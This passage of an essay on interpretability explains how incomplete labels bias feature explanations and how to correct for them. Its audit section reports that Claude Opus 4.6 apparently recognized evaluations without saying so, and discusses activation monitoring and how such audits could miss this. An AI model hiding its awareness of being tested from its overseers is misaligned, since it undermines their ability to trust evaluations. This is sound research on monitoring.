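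The measure of popularity shouldn't depend on the annotations. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines a similar count with page views and other statistics. These choices may be reasonable for benchmarks of what language models know, but matching people by statement count could pair a famous person whom curators neglected with an obscure one they documented thoroughly.

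Page views are better, though far from perfect. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that models assign to an entity's name, a rough measure of how familiar the entity is to the model. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so two people with equal page views can still differ in how familiar they are to a model. If the training data are public, an analyst can count mentions directly, as *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) did for the OLMo models. Those counts correlated strongly with Wikipedia popularity.

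A low score doesn't always rule out an award feature, because some people labelled as non-winners may have won without it being recorded. If 30% of them did, even a perfect award feature would score only about 85%, since it would average 50% on pairs in which both people had won. Using an award with a complete public list of winners, such as the Nobel Prize, avoids this problem. RAVEL's Nobel data aren't enough for this test because they include only laureates.

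The model may also never have learned who won. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. They measured how well a linear map could approximate the model's own steps from a subject, such as France, to an answer, such as Paris. In OLMo 7B, the map consistently worked well for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average in the training data. The map's quality correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared (0.66).

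By the same reasoning, if texts rarely mention a winner's award, a model may not represent it, even if it represents the award of an equally famous winner. Keeping only winners whose awards the model can name would help, but would bring back the selection problem in RAVEL. It seems better to report results both for all winners and for those whose awards the model can name.

### Dates, languages and authors

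Which metadata a document lacks often depends on where the text came from. A newspaper archive has a date for every article, while a collection of forum posts may have none. Gurnee and Tegmark used *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 to test whether activations encode time, and predictions from the largest model's activations explained about 75% of the variance in publication date. All of these headlines had dates, so we can't assume that the result holds for undated texts.

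Suppose a feature responds to discussion of the 2016 US election. It is active on 200 newspaper articles, 180 of them from 2016, and on 800 undated forum posts, 200 of which were in fact written in 2016. An analyst who drops the undated posts finds that 90% of the remaining texts are from 2016 and concludes that the feature tracks that year. The true share is 38%, because people kept arguing about the election online for years. Missing author labels can mislead in the same way. If a collection has author labels for novels but not for fan fiction, a feature for a style that thousands of amateurs imitate may look like a feature for one famous novelist.

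An analyst who knows where each text came from can score the feature within each well-labelled source and limit the explanation to texts of that kind, as with the merged image datasets in Network Dissection.

Language labels are probably the most complete, because software can identify the language of most texts. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) identifies language features by calculating the share of each language's text segments on which a feature is active. The result still depends on which languages the data include. If Polish were the only Slavic language included, a feature that responds to all Slavic languages would look like a Polish feature. A document's label can also be wrong for part of its text. If a French feature is active on a French quotation in an English article, an analyst using document labels would count this as an error.

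Many benchmarks avoid missing annotations by using only labelled texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes the default SAEBench tests, which include datasets for identifying languages, topics and the professions of people in short biographies. A feature that responds to anything about hospitals may do well at finding nurses among those biographies. The test can't reveal that the feature isn't specific to nurses, because it contains no other texts about hospitals.

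### Explanations written by another model

A language model can explain a feature without any metadata. The researcher gives the model texts that strongly activate the feature and asks what the texts have in common. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to annotate features automatically. The paper's examples of interpretable features, drawn from Wikipedia text, include one for reviews by music critics and one for the punk band the Ramones.

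Missing annotations can directly affect an explanation of a language-model feature only if the researcher also provides database records, as Simon and Zou did when they asked Claude to describe protein features. Two other problems can produce similar mistakes, but they need different fixes.

The first is that the examples may not be typical of the texts that activate the feature. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature in a chat version of an earlier Gemma model whose strongest examples are mostly news sentences about things that nobody has yet disclosed or found out, such as the cause of a fire. An explanation based on these examples would probably mention undisclosed information. But the same feature, measured just before the model answers a question, separates correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.73. The examples suggest a related concept, but a reader couldn't tell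 from them that the feature helps predict the model's mistakes.

This is only one feature, chosen because it separated right answers from wrong ones, so we can't infer from it how often the strongest examples mislead. None of the studies here measures that. Simon and Zou reduced the problem in their protein work by giving Claude examples with a range of activations.

Using a wider range of activations doesn't stop famous subjects from dominating the examples. Suppose a feature responds equally to every punk band. In the available texts, one famous band has 10,000 mentions, and 100 obscure bands have 10 each. About 18 of 20 randomly chosen examples will mention the famous band, and the explaining model may reasonably name the feature after it.

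The usual check might not catch an explanation that names one famous band when the feature responds to several. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a test in SAEBench that uses a language model as a judge. In tests of this kind, the judge sees an explanation and must identify the texts that activate the feature. Given only the famous band's name, it could find 91% of the active texts with no false positives. Allowing only one example per band would expose the error. The error occurs even though every text is complete and no label is missing.

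Second, the explaining model may have learned too little about obscure subjects to identify what they have in common. If the examples name five famous Estonian poets, it may recognize the connection, but if the poets are obscure, it may output only "names of people". That explanation is too broad, much like one for a feature whose top genes have only general annotations.

Models know less about obscure subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA 3 8B recalled the correct fact in 5% of cases for subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and in 52% for those with the most. *Beyond Questions* reports a smaller difference for GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Its recall of facts rose from 24% for the least popular entities to 39% for the most popular, while its precision stayed between 75% and 79%. Llama 4 Scout's recall was 6% to 8% at every level of popularity.

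Newer models may know more, and these figures measure knowledge, not the quality of explanations. An explaining model can also learn a lot from the examples. For example, if a text says that someone is an Estonian poet, the model doesn't need to have heard of the person.

A researcher can find which problem affects an explanation by changing one thing at a time. If adding weaker examples or limiting each subject to one example changes the explanation, the original examples were unrepresentative. If adding a sentence about who each person is makes the explanation more specific, the explaining model lacked that knowledge. For explanations that use database records, the researcher can hide some records and see whether the explanation changes.

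### Feature audits in 2026

Anthropic now uses explanations of model activity to check its models before release and to investigate problems afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool Anthropic uses for this, a pair of language models. One writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

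Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude had apparently recognized that it was being evaluated but didn't say so in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, which matters because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is doing.

The tool avoids several of the problems above. It needs no database, and it describes the activations at a particular moment instead of summarizing a feature from its strongest examples. Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study, so the explaining model starts with the same information about obscure subjects as the model it explains. But common subjects probably appear more often in its training, which could make its descriptions of rare ones less accurate. This is an inference from how the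 training works; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report it.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to more immediate safety work. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring only what they write may miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations directly.

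Familiar text could still mislead auditors who use named features. Suppose a feature is active whenever a model works on a well-known safety test, and auditors conclude that it tracks whether the model has recognized an evaluation. The feature may only respond to text that was common in the training data. If so, it would stay inactive on a new test even if the model recognized the test as an evaluation, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't. They could check by measuring the feature on equally familiar texts that aren't tests, and on unpublished tests that are explicitly labeled as tests.

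## What can be corrected with the labels already available?

Before collecting new labels, an analyst can check whether uneven label coverage is likely to have affected an explanation, and can often correct part of the error. Every correction depends on an assumption about why labels are missing, so it makes sense to start with checks that don't need one.

### Checking for uneven coverage

The simplest check is to sort inputs into bins by how strongly they activate the feature, then plot the share of inputs annotated in each bin. In the X and Y example, with the 9,000 inactive inputs included, 26% of active inputs and 63% of inactive ones are annotated.

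Measuring label coverage in several bins of activation strength is more informative than only comparing active and inactive inputs. Coverage could be 60% among all active inputs but only 15% among the 20 strongest, so a name based on those 20 would depend on just three labeled inputs.

The next step is to repeat the comparison among equally popular inputs. In the example, coverage is 10% for obscure inputs and 90% for popular ones, whether or not they activate the feature. Popularity therefore accounts for the whole gap between 26% and 63%, which makes it a good variable to adjust for. With more variables, the analyst can fit a regression that uses them and activation to predict whether an input has an annotation, then check whether activation improves the prediction beyond what the other variables provide.

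If activation still helps predict coverage, something else related to the feature affects coverage. It could be an unmeasured property, such as the language of a product listing, or the concept itself. For example, suppose the concept is sandals, and staff annotate 50% of sandals and 10% of other products at every level of popularity. If sandals make up 65% of the products that activate a feature and 5% of those that don't, coverage is 36% among the active products and 12% among the inactive ones. The analyst can't tell from this gap whether the concept or an unmeasured property caused it. Finding no gap is reassuring, though two effects could cancel.

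The analyst should also calculate the feature's score separately for each popularity group. If 31% of annotated active inputs had concept X in both groups, weighting the groups differently would not change the overall figure. In the example, all of these inputs have X in the obscure group and none do in the popular group, so the overall figure depends entirely on the weights.

### Worst-case bounds

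An analyst who is unwilling to assume anything about the 740 unannotated active inputs can still work out the most extreme possibilities. If none of them has X, its share is 80/1,000, or 8%. If all of them do, it is 820/1,000, or 82%. The same calculation puts Y between 18% and 92%. In general,

recorded precision ≤ true precision ≤ recorded precision + share of active inputs without annotations

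The two ranges overlap almost completely, so it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which concept is more common. These bounds would establish that Y is more common only if its recorded lead, currently 100 inputs, exceeded the number of unannotated inputs. That can't happen if fewer than half of the active inputs are annotated. For a source that records only positives, the upper bound is always 100%, because no input is known to lack the concept.

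*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that problems of this sort improve only with a different, better type of data, such as data with fewer missing values. Statisticians have long found the bounds frustrating. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing data but abandoned them because they were often very conservative.

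In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defends reporting the bounds anyway. Bounds make it explicit that stronger findings require stronger assumptions, while a single figure can hide a fragile assumption. That seems right for features too. Here, X is the more common concept if at least 421 of the 740 unannotated inputs (57%) have it, assuming that every input has one concept or the other. An analyst may know enough about obscure inputs to judge whether that is likely, even without knowing the exact share.

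### Weighting records by coverage

Inverse-probability weighting replaces the worst case with an estimate. Each annotated input counts as 1/e inputs, where e is the coverage of inputs like it. An obscure input with 10% coverage stands for 10 inputs, and a popular one with 90% coverage stands for 1.11:

| | Annotated | Coverage | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 10% | 80/0.1 = 800 |
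| Y | 180 | 90% | 180/0.9 = 200 |

Weighting recovers the true counts. When the weights depend only on popularity group, it gives the same result as reweighting the groups, as in the sandal example, but it also works with many variables at once.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

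1,000² / (80 × 10² + 180 × 1.11²) ≈ 122

The 260 records are worth about as much as 122 equally weighted ones, because 80 of them carry four fifths of the weight.

Small coverages also have to be estimated accurately. If the analyst puts coverage of obscure inputs at 5% instead of 10%, the estimate for X doubles to 1,600. The same five-point error for popular inputs raises Y only from 200 to 212. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) tested a coverage model that was slightly wrong but looked trustworthy, using an artificial population with a mean of 210. The typical error (root mean square) grew from 8.4 to 12.1 when the sample increased from 200 to 1,000, because larger samples were more likely to contain a few very large weights.

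Analysts often deal with large weights by capping them or removing the records that have them. Kang and Schafer advise against removal because those records contain the best information about the missing inputs. In our example, removing every record with a weight above 5 would delete all the evidence for X. Grouping inputs with similar coverage and giving each group one weight is safer, though it leaves some bias.

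Inverse probability weighting requires that every kind of input has some chance of being annotated and that labels are missing at random given the variables used to compute the weights (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*).

The first condition fails if nobody has annotated any obscure inputs. Weighting can't account for the 800 obscure active inputs when there are no records of them to weight, and software that rescales the weights to total 100% would report that every active input has Y. The analyst can catch this by adding up the weights before rescaling. The total should be about 1,000, the number of active inputs, but here it is 200.

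If only part of a group has no coverage, the analyst can combine weighting with bounds. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does this for reviewers' scores that can't be estimated from its data, filling them in first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. Suppose 200 of the 800 obscure inputs are in a language that no annotator reads, and the 80 obscure records all come from the other 600. Weighting gives 600 inputs with X and 200 with Y, leaving 200 unknown. X's share is therefore between 60% and 80%, so X is more common than Y.

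### How wrong would the coverage have to be?

The second condition fails if coverage depends on the concept even among equally popular inputs. The analyst can't check this with the existing labels, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that the condition ever holds exactly. But the analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose we trust the 90% coverage for Y but not the 10% for X. The estimate for X is 80 divided by its coverage:

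| Assumed coverage of X | Estimated X | Estimated Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 |
| 20% | 400 | 200 |
| 40% | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 133 | 200 |

X stays ahead until its assumed coverage exceeds 40%, which is four times the coverage measured for obscure inputs. This calculation allows for active inputs that have neither concept. At 40% coverage, there would be 600 such inputs, all without a record. This could happen if annotators record nothing when they find neither X nor Y.

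If every active input must have exactly one of the two concepts, X's lead over Y is less secure. The estimates must then add up to 1,000, so a higher coverage for X implies a lower coverage for Y. X and Y tie at 500 each when their coverages are 16% and 36%. The analyst should therefore decide whether an input can have neither concept before quoting a threshold.

A threshold is useful only if the analyst can judge whether the true value could lie beyond it. Zhao and colleagues describe an early example. In 1958 Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as prevalent in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the link, which seemed unlikely. For X, the analyst could ask people who know the database whether annotators might have found 40% of the obscure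 inputs with this concept.

When both answers appear in every group, the analyst can let coverage vary in all groups at once. Zhao and colleagues limit this variation with a number Λ, the largest factor by which an input's odds of being annotated can differ from the odds predicted by the known variables. Setting Λ = 1 means the labels are missing at random. With Λ = 2, the odds can be between half and twice the predicted odds, so a predicted coverage of 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

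In the earlier example where staff checked 10% of obscure products and 90% of popular ones, weighting gave a precision of 65% for "sandal". Giving recorded sandals the largest weights that Λ allows and other products the smallest produces the upper limit, and the reverse produces the lower one:

| Λ | Possible precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 1.5 | 51% to 76% |
| 2 | 41% to 83% |

If one answer is even modestly more likely to be recorded than another, the result becomes quite uncertain. These ranges don't include sampling error, which Zhao and colleagues add by resampling the data many times and repeating the calculation on each sample.

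### Filling in the missing labels

Imputation fills in the missing labels instead of reweighting the recorded ones. In the same sandal example, 75% of the annotated obscure products are sandals, as are 25% of the annotated popular ones. Applying these rates to the 720 unannotated obscure products and the 20 unannotated popular ones gives 545 expected sandals. Adding the 105 on record brings the total to 650, for a precision of 65%.

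If an analyst filled each gap once and then treated the result as real data, the estimate would look too certain. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with random draws from the model, analyses each completed dataset, and averages the results. The variance of the average is

average variance within the datasets + (1 + 1/M) × variance between them

where M is the number of datasets. Suppose five imputations give precisions of 61%, 68%, 65%, 62% and 69%. The average is 65%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Treating any one of the completed datasets as fully observed would give a standard error of only 1.5 points. The random draws must also reflect uncertainty about the model, which here means that the 75% comes from only 80 products.

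Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) explain in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* that imputation is usually more efficient than weighting, but that a poor imputation model can cause considerable bias when a lot of data is missing. They examine a compromise, similar to the survey practice described earlier, that imputes isolated gaps and uses weights to account for cases with large blocks missing. Researchers had used this approach in a study of people born in Britain in 1958, 41% of whom missed the visit at age 45. They used weights to adjust for the people who missed the visit and imputed individual missing values for those who attended.

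An analyst who combines weighting and imputation should include the variables that determine the weights in the imputation model. If the model leaves out popularity, for instance, it will fill in missing labels for obscure products using rates that come mostly from popular ones.

### Imputing labels from the activations

Predicting missing labels from the network's own activations is circular if the analyst then uses those labels to explain the same activations. The method is appealing because activations exist for every input and often predict concepts well.

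In the first catalogue of 200 products, the feature was active on 15 recorded sandals, 5 other products and 10 products with no record. It was inactive on 10 recorded sandals, 70 other products and 90 with no record. The scores depend heavily on how the analyst fills the 100 gaps:

| Treatment of the gaps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fill in the likelier answer, given the activation | 0.83 | 0.71 |
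| Draw at random, given the activation | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Draw at random, ignoring the activation | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The method in the second row is circular. Three quarters of the recorded active products are sandals, so it labels all 10 active blanks as sandals and none of the inactive ones. Both scores rise, although the method adds no new information about the 100 products.

Random draws avoid this inflation, but they only extend the pattern among recorded products to the others, so the precision of 0.75 still comes from the 20 recorded active products. Leaving the activation out weakens any real association, because it fills the gaps as if the feature were unrelated to sandals.

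It is safer to use information from outside the network, such as the product's description or photograph. If that information predicts the label well, including the activation in the model matters much less. A second neural network isn't necessarily outside information, since it may have learned from the same incomplete records. Whatever the method, the analyst should report how much of the score comes from imputed labels.

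### Combining weights and predictions

A doubly robust estimate uses both a model of the labels and a model of coverage, and is correct in large samples if either model is right. One version, which Kang and Schafer trace to survey statisticians in the 1970s, is

estimate = average of mᵢ over all inputs + (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)/eᵢ over annotated inputs

Here n is the number of inputs, mᵢ is the predicted chance that input i has the concept, yᵢ is 1 if its record confirms the concept and 0 if not, and eᵢ is its coverage. The first part is a prediction, and the second corrects it using the weighted errors on annotated inputs.

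Suppose the prediction model for the sandal example ignores popularity and gives every active product a 40% chance of being a sandal, the share among all 260 records. This is 35 points too low for obscure products and 15 points too high for popular ones. With the right coverages, the correction is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 15 = 25 points, which raises the estimate to 65%. If the predictions are right but the coverages are wrong, the errors average zero in both groups, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is again 65%.

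This protection fails if both models are wrong. If, for every product, one model predicts 40% and the other gives a coverage of 26%, the errors cancel and the estimate stays at 40%.

When both models are wrong, a doubly robust estimate can be much less accurate than the prediction model alone. In Kang and Schafer's artificial population, both models were wrong but looked reasonable. With 1,000 cases, the prediction model alone had a root-mean-square error of 1.7, while the doubly robust estimate had an error of 157. A few extreme samples caused most of this error, but even the median error was 5.32, compared with 1.15 for prediction alone. Kang and Schafer conclude that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". Other doubly robust methods in their comparison handled large weights better, but none improved on prediction alone.

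A doubly robust estimate combines a model of which inputs get labelled with a model of what the missing labels would be, and only one of them has to be correct. For a neural feature, both models would probably rely on the same rough measure of popularity, so both could easily be wrong. The estimate is worth calculating when coverage is well above zero in every group, and less so when a few inputs of a rarely labelled kind would dominate it.

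### Correcting scores from positive-only records

The methods so far need records of which inputs lack the concept, or at least of which inputs someone has checked. Many databases have neither. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) shows that analysts can still recover precision if they know how common the concept really is. *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning* (Ramola, Jain and Radivojac, 2019) extends the approach to F1 and other combined scores.

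Let γ be recall, θ the share of all inputs on which the feature is active, and π the share of all inputs that have the concept. The analyst can calculate θ without any labels. If the recorded positives are a random sample of all positives, the share of them that activate the feature is an unbiased estimate of γ. Then

precision = πγ/θ and F1 = 2πγ/(π + θ)

Imagine a catalogue of 10,000 products with 200 recorded sandals, when there are really 600. One feature is broader than the other:

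| | Broad feature | Narrow feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active products | 500 | 250 |
| Active recorded sandals | 120 | 80 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Precision, blanks as negatives | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Precision, corrected | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| F1, blanks as negatives | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| F1, corrected | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Counting blanks as negatives makes both features look poor and gives the narrow one the higher F1. The correction reverses their order. Missing labels reduce measured precision, which gives an unfair advantage to a feature that activates on fewer products.

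Missing labels can also change which activation threshold looks best. In a theoretical case from Ramola and colleagues, the true maximum F1 was 0.77 but the measured maximum was 0.30, and they occurred at different thresholds. This matters for studies such as Simon and Zou's, which choose the threshold with the best F1 for each concept.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between "active" and "has the concept" when each is coded as 0 or 1, doesn't have this problem. Under the same assumptions, missing labels multiply it by the same constant for every feature and threshold. In the table's example, the broad feature scores higher both before correction (0.36 against 0.34) and after (0.64 against 0.61). An analyst who can't estimate π could use the coefficient to compare features or thresholds for one concept. The constant differs between concepts, so the coefficient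 doesn't help in choosing a feature's name.

Ramola and colleagues also account for false records. If 10% of the 200 recorded sandals weren't sandals, and there were still 600 real ones, the broad feature's recall would be 0.67 instead of 0.60. The false records lower measured recall because the feature is rarely active on them. This correction could matter, given the error rates Maertens and colleagues cite for gene annotations.

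The precision estimate depends on π. Assuming 400 sandals instead of 600 would give the broad feature an estimated precision of 0.48, and assuming 900 would give 1.08, which is impossible. An estimate above 1 is a sign that either π is too high or the recorded sandals aren't a random sample.

Ramola and colleagues tested the corrections on 14 datasets after hiding labels. When they used the true share of positives and the true error rate, the corrected scores were nearly perfect. When they used estimates instead, the corrected scores were generally slightly too high, but still much closer to the true scores than the uncorrected ones were. The recorded positives in these tests were random samples of all positives, so the tests don't show how well the method works when popular items have more records.

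Software can estimate π by comparing the recorded positives with everything else, but this often relies on the same random-sample assumption. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* presents one method that needs the assumption and another designed to work without it. In simulations, the method that needs it nearly always overestimated the share of positives among unlabelled cases, with a larger percentage error when the share was small. Most concepts are rare, so an analyst who used this method would tend to report precision that is too high.

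### Estimating coverage from a tag's frequency

Researchers who train models to suggest tags face the same gaps on a huge scale, since nobody checks an article against hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia categories. Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking & Other Missing Label Applications*, proposed dividing each recorded tag by its coverage, and estimating that coverage from how often the tag appears:

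coverage = 1 / (1 + C(Nₜ + B)⁻ᴬ), with C = (log N − 1)(B + 1)ᴬ

N is the number of items, Nₜ is the number with tag t on record, and A and B are constants that set the shape of the curve. More common tags get higher coverage.

They fitted the curve to Wikipedia using its category hierarchy. An article in "1300 in Italy" should also be in "14th century in Italy". They found 10 articles labeled "14th century in Italy" and another 45 that had only a narrower category, so they estimated that 10/55, or 18%, of the articles that should have the label do have it. They made a similar estimate for Amazon products that people view or buy together. For other datasets, they recommended the average of the two sets of constants, A = 0.55 and B = 1.5.

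This could help with concepts that annotators rarely use, but it doesn't correct for neglected inputs, because it assumes that a tag has the same coverage on every input. In the X and Y example, X is recorded for 380 of the 10,000 inputs and Y for 5,580. The default curve estimates the coverage of Y at 89%, close to the true 90%, but it estimates the coverage of X at 66% instead of 10%. The corrected counts for the active inputs are then about 121 for X and 201 for Y, so Y still appears to be the main concept.

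*On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the curve on several grounds, including its unreasonable dependence on the size of the dataset. With the default constants, a tag on 10 of 62,423 films has an estimated coverage of 19%. If we copied the whole dataset 100 times, the estimate would rise to 65%, although the copies contain no new information. This dependence makes it hard to justify borrowing A and B from another dataset.

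The Wikipedia estimates are also less secure than the smooth curve suggests. Coverage varied widely among tags with similar frequencies. When Schultheis and colleagues tried to reproduce the procedure, only about 40,000 of 500,000 categories had enough narrower categories to qualify. The hierarchy also reveals only one kind of omission, and they point out that an analyst can add any missing category it reveals. They also doubt that a tag's coverage is constant across articles. Editors are unlikely to forget the "Italy" tag on an article with Italy in its title, but they might forget it on one that concerns Italy less obviously.

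The clearest sign of trouble is that corrected scores can exceed 100%. For one tagging algorithm, the share of top suggestions that were correct came to 197% on a Wikipedia dataset and 326% on an Amazon one, so the assumed coverages must have been too low. Published results usually don't show this because researchers divide by the highest score any algorithm could have achieved, which turns these figures into 31% and 30%.

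Even so, rough coverages can be better than none for training a model. Jain, Prabhu and Varma found this in a simulation with deliberately wrong values of A. Schultheis and colleagues found something similar on a recommendation dataset where some users had rated randomly chosen items, which let them measure accuracy fairly. The top suggestion was correct 61% of the time without any correction, 66% with the default curve, and 74% when they estimated each item's coverage directly. Calculating a feature's precision, however, requires an accurate coverage, and the direct estimates were possible only because users had rated randomly chosen items.

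## Which new labels would settle what a feature tracks?

An analyst can avoid assuming anything about why labels are missing by drawing unannotated inputs at random and asking people to label them all.

In the X and Y example, 740 of the 1,000 active inputs have no annotation. Of these, 720 have X and 20 have Y. If the analyst draws 74 of the 740 by lot, the sample should contain about 72 with X and 2 with Y. Scaling up gives 740 × 72/74 = 720 unrecorded inputs with X. Adding the 80 on record makes 800, or 80% of the active inputs, with a standard error of

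(740/1,000) × √(0.973 × 0.027/74) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

This formula is rough when only two inputs in the sample have Y. An exact method gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 82%, which is still far narrower than the worst-case bounds of 8% to 82%.

The original annotators may have skipped these 740 inputs for any reason, including that the inputs have X. Although the labels are missing not at random, a random sample of the 740 still represents all of them, because only chance determines which inputs the analyst draws.

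Even fewer labels would be enough to show that X is more common, since that requires only 57% of the 740 inputs to have it. A random sample of 20 would usually contain 19 or 20 inputs with X. With 19, the 95% interval for X's share of the 740 starts at 75%.

The labellers have to give an answer for every input drawn. If they skip the ones they find hard, the sample will have selective gaps too. The sample also represents only the list it was drawn from, so it provides no evidence about products that the analyst removed before training. If the existing annotations may contain errors, the analyst should also draw some already annotated inputs and relabel them.

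### Sampling by activation and popularity

Labels on active inputs are enough to estimate precision, but recall also depends on how many inactive inputs have the concept. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), two people checked 303 sentences that a language model had flagged as possible citations of prediction-market odds. The model's precision was 98.7% by the first person's labels, but the check couldn't measure how many citations the model had missed. Neither person saw the model's answers, and people who label inputs for a feature likewise shouldn't see its activations.

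Suppose an analyst can afford 200 labels for the feature in the sandal example, where staff had checked 10% of obscure products and 90% of popular ones. Add some inactive products, so that 9,240 products have no annotation. A simple random sample would include only about 16 active ones. For estimating the total number of unrecorded sandals, the best split gives each group labels in proportion to

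size of group × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of sandals in the group:

| Unannotated products | Number | Share that are sandals | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, obscure | 720 | 75% | 42 |
| Active, popular | 20 | 25% | 1 |
| Inactive, obscure | 8,000 | 2% | 150 |
| Inactive, popular | 500 | 1% | 7 |

The standard error of the total falls from about 174 sandals to 105. The standard error of the feature's precision falls from about 8 points to 5, and would fall further if the analyst moved labels from the inactive groups to the active ones. Every group should get at least a few labels, so the second row needs more than one label.

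The analyst must weight each label by the number of products it represents. An obscure inactive product in the sample represents about 53 others like it, while an obscure active one represents 17.

The analyst doesn't yet know the shares in the third column, so they have to use a guess or a small pilot to choose the first items to label. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) first sample uniformly until they have at least 30 labels. They then shift towards items whose labels are harder to predict, but keep a minimum chance of selection for every item. Without that minimum, a kind of input that looked uninteresting early on could drop out of the estimate.

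### When the new labels contain errors

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes by the labellers. If a share s of the inputs with a concept get the right label, and a share t of those without it do, the labelled share is

s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

If labellers mistook X for Y 10% of the time, and Y for X equally often, they would mark about 65 of the 74 inputs as X instead of 72. The estimate for X would then fall from 80% to 73%, a drop of five times the standard error.

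False positives matter most for rare concepts. Among the 8,000 obscure inactive products, 160 are sandals. A labeller who mistakes 1% of the other products for sandals would add about 78 false ones, which would make the feature's estimated recall too low. Obscure inputs are probably also the hardest to label correctly, so errors may be most common where the analyst most needs good labels.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) corrects such errors with a second random sample. Two people label every sampled item, and an expert decides the label for a random subset. The researcher chooses each item's probability of expert review. The expert can review disagreements more often, but must also review some items on which the two people agree, because both may be wrong. For example, if they agree on 64 of the 74 inputs, an expert could review the 10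 disagreements and a random 16 of the 64. Each mistake found among the 16 would then represent four among the 64.

In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, when the ordinary labels contained useful information, this correction reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. The confidence intervals still contained the true value as often as they should. But Chew and Williams define the truth for subjective tasks as whatever label the expert process would assign, so the correction won't help if the expert knows as little about an obscure input as everyone else.

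### Letting a language model label everything

A language model can label every unannotated input cheaply, but its errors may favour one concept. Prediction-powered inference measures those errors on a random subset that people have also labelled, then subtracts the average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of a mean as

estimate = average of f over N inputs − average of (f − Y) over n inputs

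Here f is the model's label, Y is the human label, the N inputs have only model labels, and the n inputs have both. The standard error is

√(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Suppose a feature is active on 10,200 unannotated products. People label a random 200 of them and find 124 sandals. The language model labels 140 of the same 200 as sandals, with 20 false positives and 4 false negatives, so it overstates the share of sandals by 8 points. It labels 70% of the other 10,000 as sandals. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimate of 62%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would also give 62%, but with a standard error of 3.4 points. Reaching 2.4 points with human labels alone would take about 400 of them.

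The formula resembles the doubly robust estimate, which can fail badly when the models of both labels and coverage are wrong. Here the coverage model can't be wrong, because the analyst set the chance of selection. The analyst can also safely use labels predicted from the network's own activations as f. Filling gaps with those predictions inflates the feature's score, but in this formula the human labels remove their average error.

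*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must not come from a model fitted to the same human labels. An analyst who adjusts the language model's instructions until it agrees with the 200 human labels will underestimate its errors on other examples. Using a separate set of labels to write the instructions avoids this.

Model labels can also make an estimate less precise. Nearly all the unannotated inputs in the X and Y example have X, so 74 human labels already give a standard error of 1.4 points. Adding labels from a language model that is wrong 5% of the time would raise it to about 2 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a number λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the model. It multiplies f by λ throughout the formula, so λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased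 for any fixed λ, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), and a suitable λ keeps its variance no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

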